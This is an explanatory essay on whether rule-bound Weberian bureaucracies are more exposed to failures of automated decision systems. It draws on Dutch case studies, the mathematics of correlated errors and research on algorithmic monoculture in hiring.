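# Does legal-rational governance make societies more exposed to AI system failures?

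## What does the claim say, and what is legal-rational governance?

Legal-rational governance is rule through general written laws and procedures, which appointed officials apply to everyone in the same impersonal way. The term comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920), and it fits most modern tax offices and benefit agencies at least roughly. The claim is that states that rely heavily on this kind of rule are more exposed to AI system failures than states that leave more to the judgment of individual officials. The argument is that uniform written procedures are easy to turn into software, which repeats a mistake in every case it handles, and that by then few people remain who might notice the mistake.

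Suppose a benefits agency updates its software on a Sunday night, and one new rule wrongly counts a heating grant, which every claimant received once in January, as regular monthly income. By Monday morning every claimant's payment has dropped. If the same instruction had gone out on paper to three hundred caseworkers, some would have applied it, while others would have called a supervisor or set the file aside after seeing the pensioner in front of them. The harm would have been smaller and less uniform, but also harder to correct. People who reject the claim start from this last point, since the agency with the software can correct every payment on Tuesday night.

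### Weber's types of authority

Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, asked why people obey. Habit, affection and self-interest all play a part, but he thought that even together they did not reliably sustain a regime. Rulers also cultivate a belief that their rule is legitimate, and Weber sorted regimes by the grounds of that belief.

Under traditional authority, people obey a chief because long-standing custom puts him over them. They owe him personal loyalty, and custom binds him too. Under charismatic authority, they follow a prophet or a war leader because they believe he has exceptional gifts. Such a leader has no salaried officials or code of law, and judges each dispute afresh. Under legal authority, people obey an impersonal order of rules. They obey an official only because the rules put him in his post, and only within its powers. A tax inspector, for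 example, may demand a shopkeeper's accounts but may not send the shopkeeper on errands.

Legal authority in its purest form works through a bureaucracy, which Weber described in the bureaucracy chapter of *Economy and Society* (English edition 1968). Each office has a fixed area of responsibility. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and citizens can appeal a lower office's decision to a higher one. Officials have specialist training, work from written files, and follow general rules that a newcomer can learn. They receive a salary and own neither the post nor its equipment. An agency with power over a matter may regulate it only through general rules, whereas rulers who govern through privileges and favours issue separate commands for each person.

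Officials of this kind handle business "without regard for persons" and according to calculable rules. Weber considered calculability more important, because a modern economy depends on predictable results.

Weber explained the advantage of a full bureaucracy over other organisations by comparing it to the advantage of a machine over unmechanised production. He also discussed the picture of a judge as an automaton that takes in documents and fees at the top and drops a verdict out at the bottom. His contemporaries angrily rejected that picture, and Weber suggested that this was perhaps because a consistently bureaucratic court would come fairly close to it. He described the ordinary official as "a small cog in a ceaselessly moving mechanism", which only the people at the very top can start or stop. An occupying army can keep a conquered country's administration running by changing the top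 officials. *Digital technologies, artificial intelligence, and bureaucratic transformation* (2022) returns to the machine comparison and argues that AI reinforces the bureaucratic tendencies of public agencies, although some observers had forecast that new technology would end them.

Both sides of the argument can draw on Weber's chapter. He conceded that bureaucracy makes it harder to treat each case on its particulars, and he thought officials hide what they know from criticism as well as they can. But bureaucracy also keeps files and provides channels of appeal, which citizens can use to show that a decision was wrong and get it reversed. A ruler who governs by personal favour need not provide either.

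### No state matches the type

Weber meant his bureaucracy as an ideal type, a deliberately one-sided model for comparison with real cases. "Ideal" here does not mean good. He called the ideal type a utopia, meaning that it exists nowhere in reality. Sager and Rosser (2021) complain in *Weberian Bureaucracy* that many later writers took the model for a description of real agencies or for advice on how to build them, though Weber intended neither.

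No country is purely legal-rational, and one country can lean different ways in different offices. Its tax office may work from published tables, so that two clerks with the same return should arrive at the same sum, while a patrol officer in the same town uses personal judgment about whom to arrest. Weber also treated this as a matter of degree. He thought England was the slowest country to bureaucratise because its older administration by local notables worked fairly well. In a passage reprinted in Hurst (2019), *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology*, Weber calls permanent public offices with fixed powers the exception in history and says that even large empires ran their most important business through the ruler's companions and court servants. Comparisons between countries therefore need to match the same kinds of office.

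An official with room for judgment is still inside legal-rational governance. Some of Weber's contemporaries wanted "creative" administrators, whom general rules would limit but not direct. Weber answered that even these administrators would have to serve impersonal purposes and give reasons that others could debate, either that the case falls under a norm or that the action is a sensible means to a public end. A caseworker with wide powers under a statute is therefore about as far from a court favourite as a clerk with a table of rates. The claim makes most sense as one about states that all govern by law but differ in how much of each decision written rules settle in advance. Comparing rule-bound states with states whose officials ignore the law would confuse discretion with lawlessness.

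### Discretion and the officials who have it

Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among several permitted outcomes in an individual case. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, such as teachers, police officers, social workers and judges. Prison guards are an extreme case, since they can write up inmates for "silent insolence" based on whether they think a look was disrespectful. Lipsky argued that choices like these add up to the policy itself. When a legislature passes a welfare law, for example, what claimants receive depends on the decisions of officials in crowded offices.

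He treated discretion as relative. An officer on traffic duty, for example, has little. More rules don't reliably reduce discretion either. In most welfare departments, the regulations were so long and changed so often that staff could apply only the most basic ones consistently.

Scholars disagree about what discretion is. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, compared several disciplines and found that lawyers see discretion as authority delegated by a rule, economists focus on agents whom nobody can fully supervise, and sociologists focus on trained judgment. Citing the legal scholar Keith Hawkins, Hupe adds that officials may receive discretion formally or simply assume it.

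Lipsky describes doctors who assumed discretion they had not been given. The Veterans Administration, which ran hospitals for former American soldiers, barred its doctors from treating outpatients, except to provide tests and similar care before an expected admission. Few of the patients treated under that exception were ever admitted. When the agency began to allow outpatient care, the number of patients under the exception at one hospital fell from 122 to 73 in five months, while the new programme took in 148.

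Clerks in Boston did something similar for a different purpose. In 1968 the city's housing authority adopted a rule to integrate its projects racially that limited applicants to the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Staff who wanted to help their traditional clientele, elderly poor whites, told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, while other applicants' files went missing.

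Lipsky expected discretion to last because he thought that many of these jobs were too complicated to reduce to a programme and that people want compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality. In 1980 he wrote that society was not prepared to abandon decisions about people to machines.

### Three kinds of automated decision system

An automated decision system is software that makes or guides decisions about individual cases. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), software partly automates a decision even when it only gives an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation.

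The simplest systems run on fixed rules. Programmers turn conditions into code, and the same facts always produce the same result. The heating-grant error comes from a system of this kind, and a person can find it by reading the code.

In statistical scoring, a model uses past cases to estimate how likely something is, for instance that a transaction is fraudulent, and the agency acts on scores above some threshold. Scores that are accurate on average can still be wrong about a particular person, and there may be no written rule for that person to dispute.

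Language models can read and write ordinary prose, so an agency can use one to summarise a claimant's file or suggest a decision to the caseworker. The summary may leave out an important fact or include one that was never in the file, and a small change in the wording of the input can change the model's answer.

Lawmakers differ on which software to cover. The European Commission's *Recital 12*, part of the preamble to the EU's AI Act, restricts the term "AI system" to software that can infer, which leaves out programs that only execute rules written by people. Canada includes fixed-rule software if it stands in for an official's judgment, but exempts software that applies a plain legal criterion such as a minimum age of 18. Both definitions are too narrow for studying failures, because a wrong fixed rule can affect every claimant in one night whether or not the law counts it as AI.

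### The four links and the meaning of exposure

The claim about rule-bound states rests on a chain of four links:

1. Codified procedures are easier to automate. An agency that already decides by written, calculable rules has done much of the programmer's work in advance, while one that relies on a caseworker's impression of a family has little to transcribe. At the far end of this development stands the system-level bureaucracy, where software decides routine cases and staff design and maintain the software.
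2. Automation makes errors correlated, meaning that mistakes occur together because many decisions share one cause.
3. Automation removes the people who would have caught the mistakes. With them goes human slack, the spare staff time, knowledge and authority that let officials notice a wrong result and depart from the procedure.
4. States that leave more to discretion keep those people, so a bad system runs into someone who can overrule it.

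Correlated errors and lost staff would trouble any state that automates. Legal-rational states are more exposed only if agencies automate codified procedures sooner and discretionary agencies keep their caseworkers. If language models can take over unwritten judgment as readily as written rules, or if discretionary agencies cut caseworkers to save money, both kinds of state are equally exposed. The argument about lost staff also assumes that the officials would have noticed the mistakes and acted on them if they had stayed.

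The chain stops at the moment of failure, but much of the harm comes later. Exposure is the harm a society should expect from AI system failures. It depends on how likely the failures are, how many people they affect, how long they last and how far anyone can undo them.

Public bodies already grade harm along similar lines. Canadian departments must fill in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2026), a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, and the resulting impact level depends partly on a decision's duration and reversibility. An earlier version rated "reversible and brief" decisions lowest and "irreversible and perpetual" ones highest. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact* defines severity by the number of people affected and the difficulty of restoring them to their former position, and also by the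 gravity of what they suffer. Gravity depends mostly on what an office decides, such as a fishing licence or the custody of a child, so a fair comparison between states has to hold gravity constant.

A state can do badly on one component of exposure and well on another, as an invented example shows. Country A runs one national benefits system, which fails once in ten years and cuts off 100,000 people for three months. The expected loss is 0.1 × 100,000 × 3, or 30,000 person-months of benefit a year. In country B, every town buys its own software. Small, steady failures there cut off 2,000 people a year, and because nobody compares the towns, each error lasts five years. The expected loss is 2,000 × 60, or 120,000 person-months a year. Country B's exposure is four times as high, even though country A's failure causes the scandal. If that failure lasted three years instead of three months,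 country A's expected loss would be 360,000 person-months a year, three times country B's. Neither country's figure includes harm that back payment cannot repair, such as an eviction in the second month.

Exposure also excludes harm that involves no AI. A clerk who turns away applicants he dislikes does not increase exposure, so a country with very low exposure could still treat applicants badly.

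## Are codified procedures easier to hand over to machines?

Much of the evidence that codified procedures are easier to hand over to machines comes from the Netherlands. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced how computers took over nearly all the cases that officials had once judged individually in two Dutch services, student grants and traffic fines. They limited their argument to "decision-making factories", large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under a legal framework, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would go the same way.

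### Student grants

Until the mid-1960s, officials at the State Student Grants Department decided whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how much to pay. The ministry saw a grant more as a favour than as a right. Most officials knew their students, since roughly the same group applied each year, and some rang them to ask how they were getting on. Officials might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

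The department's first computers only stored records and printed letters. But to print a standard letter, staff had to define standard types of decision. Officials could then assess most cases by one method, which determined the facts they asked for on a form. So automating one step forced the department to standardise the step before it. By the early 1980s officials were still legally responsible for every grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed.

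In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in detail. Clerks typed in the students' forms, the computer decided and printed the letter, and an official looked at a case only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this stage a screen-level bureaucracy. After students complained and clerks found the work dull, a reorganisation around 1996 pushed the agency towards a system-level bureaucracy. Students began to enter their own data, the software fetched income figures from the tax authority, and the clerks' jobs gradually disappeared.

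The department had no codified procedure when it bought its first computers. The detailed law came about twenty years later and largely confirmed what the machines had already made routine. This makes it harder to test whether codified procedures are easier to automate, because a country's precise rules today may partly result from early automation.

### Traffic fines

Until 1990, Dutch traffic offences fell under criminal law. A police officer who stopped a speeding driver could give a warning or write a ticket. If the driver didn't pay, the public prosecutor reviewed the case and could propose a higher or lower sum or drop the matter. After that it went to a judge. At each stage an official could ask why the driver had been speeding and whether anyone had been in danger. Police, prosecutors and courts had been putting their records on computers since the late 1970s, but they still judged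 cases one by one.

In 1990 lawmakers moved these offences into administrative law, and a new central collection agency opened with its own large information system. Cameras now photograph the number plate, police staff enter the data, and the agency's computer sends out the fine. Everyone who exceeds the limit by 15 kilometres an hour pays the same amount, whatever the circumstances. Previously, the prosecutor could lower the fine if a driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing, but the new law removed that option. Drivers can still appeal to the prosecutor, but few do. In its early years the agency didn't print its telephone number on the penalty notice.

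This case supports the first link better than student grants do. For about a decade, officials had computers while the law still called for individual judgment, and they mostly continued to exercise it. They stopped when the law became a list of offences and fixed fines.

### Which rules suit a machine

Bovens and Zouridis explain the difference with a distinction from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Some laws are conditional programmes, in which a certain result follows if certain facts hold. In *Digitaal disciplineren anno 2026*, her inaugural lecture as a professor of legislation, Lokin (2026) gives the example of an allowance for which only adults qualify. Software can check this by comparing the applicant's date of birth with the date of the application. Other laws set goals and list the interests that an official must weigh. A child-protection law might ask officials to weigh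 a child's safety against the value of keeping a family together, without giving a programmer a rule for when one outweighs the other.

They add several conditions besides the form of the law. A legal culture that prizes certainty and equal treatment helps, because its statutes tend to list the criteria and the permitted exceptions. They had the administrative law of continental Western Europe in mind. Having many similar cases also helps, as does a central organisation, since dozens of independent offices would each have less reason to pay for a system. Finally, someone has to get the system adopted, typically lawyers and system designers backed by managers who want efficiency. Once the software is running, it adds to the pressure to centralise, standardise and formalise, which makes the next system easier to build.

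The Netherlands had all of these at once, so its history can't show how much each contributed. A comparison within the Dutch tax authority helps a little. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report in *Automated Discretion* that computers do almost all of the assessment of individual taxpayers, while staff with discretion still do part of it for small and medium-sized businesses. The country, legal culture and agency are the same for both groups, and automation went further where the cases were simpler. But there are far more individual taxpayers than businesses, so volume may explain some of the gap.

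### The zenith of legal-rational authority, and its new officials

Bovens and Zouridis called the system-level bureaucracy "the zenith of legal rational authority". In Weber's ideal type, an official who bends the rules for someone he likes is a flaw, which software removes. They wrote that an expert system will not look out of the window to check whether the applicant came by car. They also cited research in similar agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. On their view, Weber would have approved, as would later critics of arbitrary officials such as the philosopher Karl Popper and the economist Friedrich Hayek.

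Bovens and Zouridis did not think discretion had vanished. A statute may grant students their travel expenses without specifying everything that counts, so whoever writes the software has to decide. They therefore describe system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts as the new equivalent of street-level officials. In the Dutch student finance system, the designers chose one reading of the travel expenses rule, and an administrative court rejected it. A caseworker who misread the rule would have affected only his own files, but the algorithm applied the designers' reading to everyone.

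By 2020 the designers had gained more freedom. At the traffic-fine agency, a small group of software developers worked in a separate building and proposed new applications to the managers. Ministers and senior managers still had to approve each change. But Zouridis and colleagues found that in child benefit and income tax, even IT experts could no longer isolate the decision rules. As the software grew over many years, the rules had become mixed up with the rest of the administrative process.

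Lokin describes what can happen when nobody checks the translation of law into software. In 2024 it came out that the Dutch employee insurance agency had for years made mistakes in deciding who should receive disability benefits and how much. The Netherlands Court of Audit investigated in 2025 and found that the agency's software applied the statutory rules incorrectly and that staff had not updated one system after the law changed. Lokin notes that the agency's quality controls had no visible routine for caseworkers, lawyers and programmers to work through the translation together. The law's precision made automation possible here but did not ensure that the software applied the law correctly.

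### How an error travels between agencies

Zouridis and colleagues also found that separate systems had grown into chains, in which one agency's output becomes another's input. Child benefit shows how this works when all goes well. A municipality registers a birth, and the record goes to the Social Insurance Bank, which pays the benefit. The bank's software prepares an application, and in a standard case the parents only have to check it. Just under 2 million people claimed child benefit in 2014. The computer made the decision in 77% of cases that year, and staff decided the rest, because the software had flagged a fraud risk or because a foreign element, such as a birth abroad, left gaps in the data. The result then goes to another agency, which starts preparing any means-tested supplement.

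An error in income data can pass through several agencies. Suppose an employer's payroll software reports a worker's bonus twice. The figure goes through the employee insurance agency to the tax authority, which pre-fills the worker's tax return with it. The worker trusts the form and signs it. The computer accepts the return, as it does some 90% of the 11 million returns filed each year, and the inflated sum is recorded in a national database as the worker's official income. Agencies that pay means-tested benefits use that database, so the worker may also lose a rent allowance, even though every agency after the employer has followed its own rules correctly. An estimated 3.5 million people pay wage tax without having to file a return, so their data enter the database without their checking a form at all.

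Such an error can be hard to undo. In law, an agency can withdraw a wrong decision retroactively, but the systems that Zouridis and colleagues studied sometimes did not allow this. If the software had stored a decision as, say, a two-digit code, staff could not delete the code and could only add a note that it was wrong. By then, other agencies may already have acted on the decision.

Lokin retells the case of a tenant whose rent allowance dropped to zero because a stranger had registered at his address. He didn't know, since the authorities do not notify the main occupant of a new registration. Neither the allowance agency nor the ministry that manages the population register could change the entry. He had to persuade his municipality that the stranger did not live with him, which is difficult to prove. Even if he succeeds, the correction applies only from that point on, so he does not recover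 the allowance he lost. The law lets agencies depart from the register in such cases, but they often follow it strictly. Lokin also describes a woman who needed fourteen years to get the number plate of her stolen car taken off her name, and even then the financial damage had not been repaired.

The heating-grant error hit every claimant of one benefit on one night, whereas a wrong entry in a chain may concern a single person but reach them through every agency that uses the record. Such errors raise exposure mainly because they last and are hard to correct. They are also easy to overlook, because one tenant wrongly recorded as having a housemate doesn't make the news. Lokin concedes, though, that limits on sharing data can harm citizens just as much as chains can.

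### Rules as code

Every agency that automates a law has to translate it into software. The OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) notes that agencies and vendors usually do this separately for each system, so the same provision may end up in several versions. Rules as code is the proposal to translate the law deliberately and openly, ideally while drafters are still writing it. The OECD (2020) popularised its definition as drafting rules "in machine-consumable languages". The idea is older. In 1986, programmers wrote the British Nationality Act in Prolog, a logic programming language (*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, 2026).

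One working example is RegelSpraak, a rule language from the Dutch tax authority. According to COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, tax specialists can read rules written in it and a computer can execute them. Supporters of such code disagree about its legal status. According to Jersey LDO, the island's legislative drafting office, a minority want the code to be the official law, while most want parliament to keep enacting ordinary text, with the code as an explanation. The 2026 OECD consultation is in line with the majority view. Under what it calls Law as Code, the state publishes an authorised executable version of the law in force, but the text remains binding and the code doesn't decide individual cases. Where the law leaves something to an official's judgment, the code should mark this and not turn it into a fixed rule.

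In 2025 and 2026, governments had many plans for Rules as Code but few finished systems. Rapson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2025), in *Rules as Code for a More Transparent and Efficient Global Economy*, urged the G7 to adopt it as a cheap way to modernise government. The OECD lists initiatives in seven countries since 2020, including France, Germany and Japan. In March 2026, a congress of 250 people in the Netherlands received a European action plan for shared standards and joint experiments (Digital Government, *Presentation of Rules as Code action plan*, 2026). Three months later, Germany's digital ministry asked for bids to supply Law as Code software for law-making. It capped the contract at €4 million over four years, a small sum for a federal government (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, *RV Law as Code*, 2026).

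The Dutch interior ministry has gone further than most in turning law into code. On code.overheid.nl it publishes an engine that runs encoded laws and shows how it reached each result. The ministry has collected some 22,000 files of Dutch legislation, but in December 2026 the engine's test set held only a couple of dozen laws, and the applications built on it were mostly proofs of concept. Artificial intelligence may speed up the encoding. Digital Government reports that the ministry and the association of Dutch municipalities are developing a tool that turns legal changes into code, so that drafters can simulate who would lose money. The accuracy of such tools is still uneven. In one test cited in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, language models consolidating German statutes got only half of single steps exactly right.

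Lokin supports the method but thinks Dutch agencies use it too late. They start their structured analysis of a law only after the lower house has passed the bill, when it is too late to change awkward wording. Some measures then start late or never start.

Rules as code also complicates the idea that countries with a continental legal culture lead in automating procedures. Australia, Canada and New Zealand have all tried it, though they inherited the common-law tradition, which Bovens and Zouridis saw as reluctant to write down relations between citizen and state. Those countries still have written tax and benefit rules, which may matter more for automation than their legal tradition. If so, "rule-bound" describes particular government offices better than it describes whole states.

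### Automation where the law is loose

One objection to the first link is that agencies also automate for reasons that have little to do with the form of the law, such as saving money. Dutch governments have cut the budgets of executive agencies since the early 1990s and, Lokin writes, saw digitalisation as the way to make the savings. Agencies that apply loosely worded laws face budget cuts too. DigitalService, the German government's software company, advertises that the new, digitally compatible electricity tax law reduces compliance costs by €15.4 million a year. Savings like that give governments a reason to rewrite loose laws as precise ones, as the Dutch did with traffic offences.

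Private companies are another driver. According to research that Zouridis and colleagues cite, outsourcing combined with automated schemes for classifying jobseekers made income support in Australia less individual. Staff still decided about individual people, but only by entering data into the system. A later comparison with Denmark found the same, and professionals there also felt more like administrators at a screen. The two countries have different legal traditions, which suggests that the tradition was not decisive. In *Digital Weberianism*, Muellerleile and Robertson (2017) argue more broadly about markets that digital systems gain legitimacy by carrying Weber's efficiency, objectivity and rationality into code, and that they shift public authority into private hands in the process.

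De Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, note that agencies use software for tasks without a single right answer, such as assigning pupils to morning or afternoon classes, and often justify it as a way to remove human bias. Agencies may therefore automate some decisions because officials have discretion and people distrust how they use it.

The same study used data on 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority to test whether software curtails discretion. Automation made the inspectors feel they had less freedom. It also made them stricter about rules and, to the researchers' surprise, more attentive to the views of others, such as colleagues. But the loss of felt freedom didn't explain either of these changes. Software evidently affects officials who keep their discretion, though not simply by reducing it.

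These examples weaken the claim that only codified offices automate, but they are consistent with a narrower version of the first link. Precise law seems to affect how far automation goes more than whether it starts. When offices classify jobseekers or inspect food businesses, software sorts cases and guides staff, but a person still makes the decision. In child benefit and traffic fines, most cases never reach a person. The Dutch tax authority does both. Its staff assess many small businesses themselves, but an algorithm chooses which cases they see.

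The gap between codified and vaguer procedures may shrink, since language models can work with vague standards that older software could not process. *Estonia Is Making AI Feasibility Assessment Mandatory in Its Legislative Process* (Lehtmets, 2026) describes a proposal that would require Estonian policymakers to consider whether automation or AI could be part of the solution each time they prepare new legislation. The planned start date was 1 May 2026.

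## Why do the errors of a single system come all at once?

One mistake in a program reaches every case the program decides. Caseworkers make mistakes too, but many of these are independent, and independent mistakes tend to even out.

An agency might have 100,000 cases, a thousand caseworkers who handle 100 each, and a new rule that is easy to misread. Each caseworker has a 5% chance of misreading the rule, independently of the others, and anyone who misreads it gets all 100 cases wrong. On average, 50 caseworkers misread it, so 5,000 cases go wrong. The total is rarely far from that. The number of caseworkers who misread the rule has a variance of 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 47.5, so its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around an average, is about 6.9 caseworkers, or 690 cases. If the agency introduced a thousand such rules, it would expect fewer than one to produce more than 7,500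 wrong cases.

Now suppose one program decides all the cases, and its programmers have the same 5% chance of misreading the rule. The expected number of wrong cases is still 5,000, but the actual number is either zero, with a 95% chance, or all 100,000, with a 5% chance. The standard deviation is 100,000 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 21,800, which is 32 times as large.

The two agencies are the extremes of a general formula. Let n deciders handle equal shares of the work, let σ² be the variance of one decider's errors, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The variance of the total is the sum of the n separate variances plus a term ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs:

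Variance of the total = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets is 1 when ρ is 0 and n when ρ is 1, where a thousand caseworkers behave like one program. It grows quickly between these values because a thousand caseworkers form about 500,000 pairs. If ρ is only 0.1, the variance is 101 times as large as for independent caseworkers, and the standard deviation is about 6,900. The thousand caseworkers then protect the agency from a bad outcome about as well as ten independent ones would. Hiring more hardly helps, since at this correlation the standard deviation can't fall below 6.9% of the caseload.

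A correlation of 0.1 is an illustration, but one that size can easily arise. Officials attend the same training, read the same circulars and fill in the same forms. Suppose head office words one circular in ten badly, and 26% of caseworkers misread a bad circular while 2.7% misread a clear one. The average error rate is still about 5%, but a bad circular leads to errors in about 26,000 cases out of 100,000 and a clear one in about 2,700, which gives a correlation of roughly 0.1. An agency that governs by detailed circulars therefore correlates its officials' errors even without computers. Discretion doesn't guarantee independent errors either, because officials can share a prejudice, as the Boston housing clerks did when they favoured elderly white applicants.

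### When the spread itself does harm

Exposure is expected harm, and the expected number of wrong cases is 5,000 at both agencies. If every wrong case did the same harm, their exposure would be equal, and correlation would affect only how the errors clustered. Correlation raises exposure when harm grows faster than the number of errors.

When staff correct errors by hand, claimants' total waiting time grows with the square of the number of errors. Suppose staff can correct 10,000 cases a month. If x cases are wrong, the last claimant waits x/10,000 months and the average claimant waits half as long, so the total wait is x²/20,000 months. The expected value of x² is the square of the average plus the variance, so for the same average number of errors, a higher variance means a longer expected total wait.

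| Who decides the 100,000 cases | Expected wrong cases | Standard deviation | Expected waiting time, all claimants together (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent caseworkers | 5,000 | 690 | 1,300 |
| 1,000 caseworkers, ρ = 0.01 | 5,000 | 2,300 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 caseworkers, ρ = 0.1 | 5,000 | 6,900 | 3,600 |
| One program | 5,000 | 21,800 | 25,000 |

A more reliable program narrows the gap but may not close it. If careful testing cut the programmers' chance of error from 5% to 1%, the expected number of wrong cases would fall to 1,000, a fifth of the caseworkers' figure. The expected waiting time would still be 5,000 months, because all the waiting would come from one very large backlog.

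The table assumes that people correct the cases by hand. If an agency can rerun its software overnight, it has no backlog, and the harm depends mostly on how soon someone notices the error.

### Spare parts and tight coupling

Engineers guard against failure by adding spare parts, and the American political scientist Martin Landau applied the idea to government in 1969. He argued that some of the duplication and overlap between offices, which administrative reformers of the time saw as waste, made government more reliable. Independent checks can make an organisation much more reliable than any of its members. If a caseworker misses 5% of errors and a supervisor independently misses 5%, both miss only 0.25%. A third independent check with the same miss rate would bring that down to about 0.01%.

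A second check helps only to the extent that it is independent of the first. If each check misses an error with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss it is p² + ρp(1 − p). When p is 5% and ρ is 0.1, that chance is about 0.7%, nearly three times the figure for independent checks. If the second check runs the same program again, ρ is 1 and the chance is still 5%, so it catches no additional errors.

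In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow called a system tightly coupled if its steps follow one another with little slack. One failure then sets off the next before anyone can step in. Perrow thought serious accidents were unavoidable in systems that were both tightly coupled and too complex for operators to follow.

There were only a few hours to catch the heating-grant error between the update on Sunday night and the payments on Monday morning. The double-counted bonus passed from an employer's payroll to a tenant's rent allowance through agencies that accepted each other's data automatically. A paper file that sits in a tray for a week is slow, but someone may open it during that week and notice a mistake. The comparison with a nuclear plant is limited, because an agency can repay money and nobody can reverse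 a meltdown. Perrow also warned that safety devices make a system more complex and can contribute to accidents themselves, so extra checks can add risk as well as expense.

### Why a better algorithm can give worse results

The comparison so far assumes that the program and the caseworkers are equally accurate. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, which the paper calls monoculture, the quality of their decisions can fall even if the algorithm is more accurate and no disaster happens. This complicates the argument, which supporters of automation would make, that the program is usually better and that this should outweigh an occasional disaster.

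In one model of hiring, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own recruiter rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a vendor. Both kinds of ranking contain mistakes, but the vendor's contains fewer. The recruiters make their mistakes independently, while two firms that buy the vendor's ranking get the same list. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available. If both firms use the vendor's ranking and it wrongly puts the best candidate fifth, both miss her. If each firm uses its own recruiter, one may rank her high enough to be hired even if the other doesn't.

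The theorem needs two conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the person at the top of either list is better on average than the person in second place on it. The second firm to choose therefore does better by using a fresh ranking than by taking the runner-up on the old one. The second condition is that a firm choosing second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival then leaves better people behind.

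When both conditions hold, for any level of human accuracy there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to buy, whatever the other firm does. Yet the two firms would hire better people overall if both kept their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox in traffic planning, where a new road can slow everyone down.

The effect does not always occur. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the conditions always hold in one standard model of ranking errors, and in another for three candidates with two common types of noise. With 15 candidates, the first condition can fail under one of those types of noise, and in a third model sharing an algorithm makes no difference. A sufficiently accurate algorithm also does better than the recruiters, since a nearly perfect list gives both firms the best people. The losses they calculated are small. In one example with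 three candidates, hiring was about 4% worse, and in another with three firms, the average value of a hire fell from 0.552 to 0.551.

Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how bad the loss could get. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that, for any number of firms and sources of advice, when each firm chooses its advice selfishly, the people hired are together worth at least half of what the best possible arrangement would achieve. Their proof assumes, roughly, that every source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. The guarantee weakens as sources violate this assumption, and it disappears if they can violate it without limit. Random mistakes satisfy the assumption, but a program that misreads a rule can put the same kind of person in the wrong place every time, and then the guarantee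 may not apply.

### Applicants whom every employer rejects

The theorem measures the loss to employers, while *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) looks at the applicants. It measures how often the same person is rejected by every decision-maker, and divides that rate by the rate chance would produce. If three employers each reject half of their applicants independently, 12.5% of people who apply to all three will be rejected by all three. If 20% are actually rejected by all three, the measure is 20 divided by 12.5, or 1.6. Anything above 1 means that the same people are rejected everywhere more often than chance would produce.

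They suspected that systems built from shared components would concentrate their failures in this way. Experiments on three datasets supported this for shared training data. The results were mixed for shared base models, which are large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks. Some methods of adaptation concentrated the failures much more than others.

Those were laboratory tests, but *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines real decisions. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for other firms. The data cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the games of at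 least 50 current employees in a role from those of random people in its database. There were 555 models, so many positions shared one. On average, the models withheld a recommendation from 42% of applications. The researchers counted these as rejections because recruiters are unlikely to look at such applications.

Of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with about 3% expected by chance at the average rejection rate. Of the 522 who applied to ten positions, 4% received none, when chance would leave practically nobody without one. That 4% is only about twenty people, but the share without a recommendation was higher than chance would predict for every number of applications. The study's own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, gave the same result.

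Identical models at different employers explain little of this, because only 42 models served more than one employer and few applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers. But the models drew on largely the same games, and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant for most of a year.

The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of 939 applicants through its other models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of the 495 models. But real people don't apply for every job. When simulated applicants applied only for positions connected to the ones they had actually chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

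Racial disparities clustered differently, in particular positions. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants' applications and 58.3% of White applicants'. That passes the American four-fifths rule, under which regulators may investigate if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. But 10.6% of the positions with enough data failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The company's earlier analysis had pooled all positions and found no such problem. A government agency that checks only its average error rate could miss a cluster of errors in the same way.

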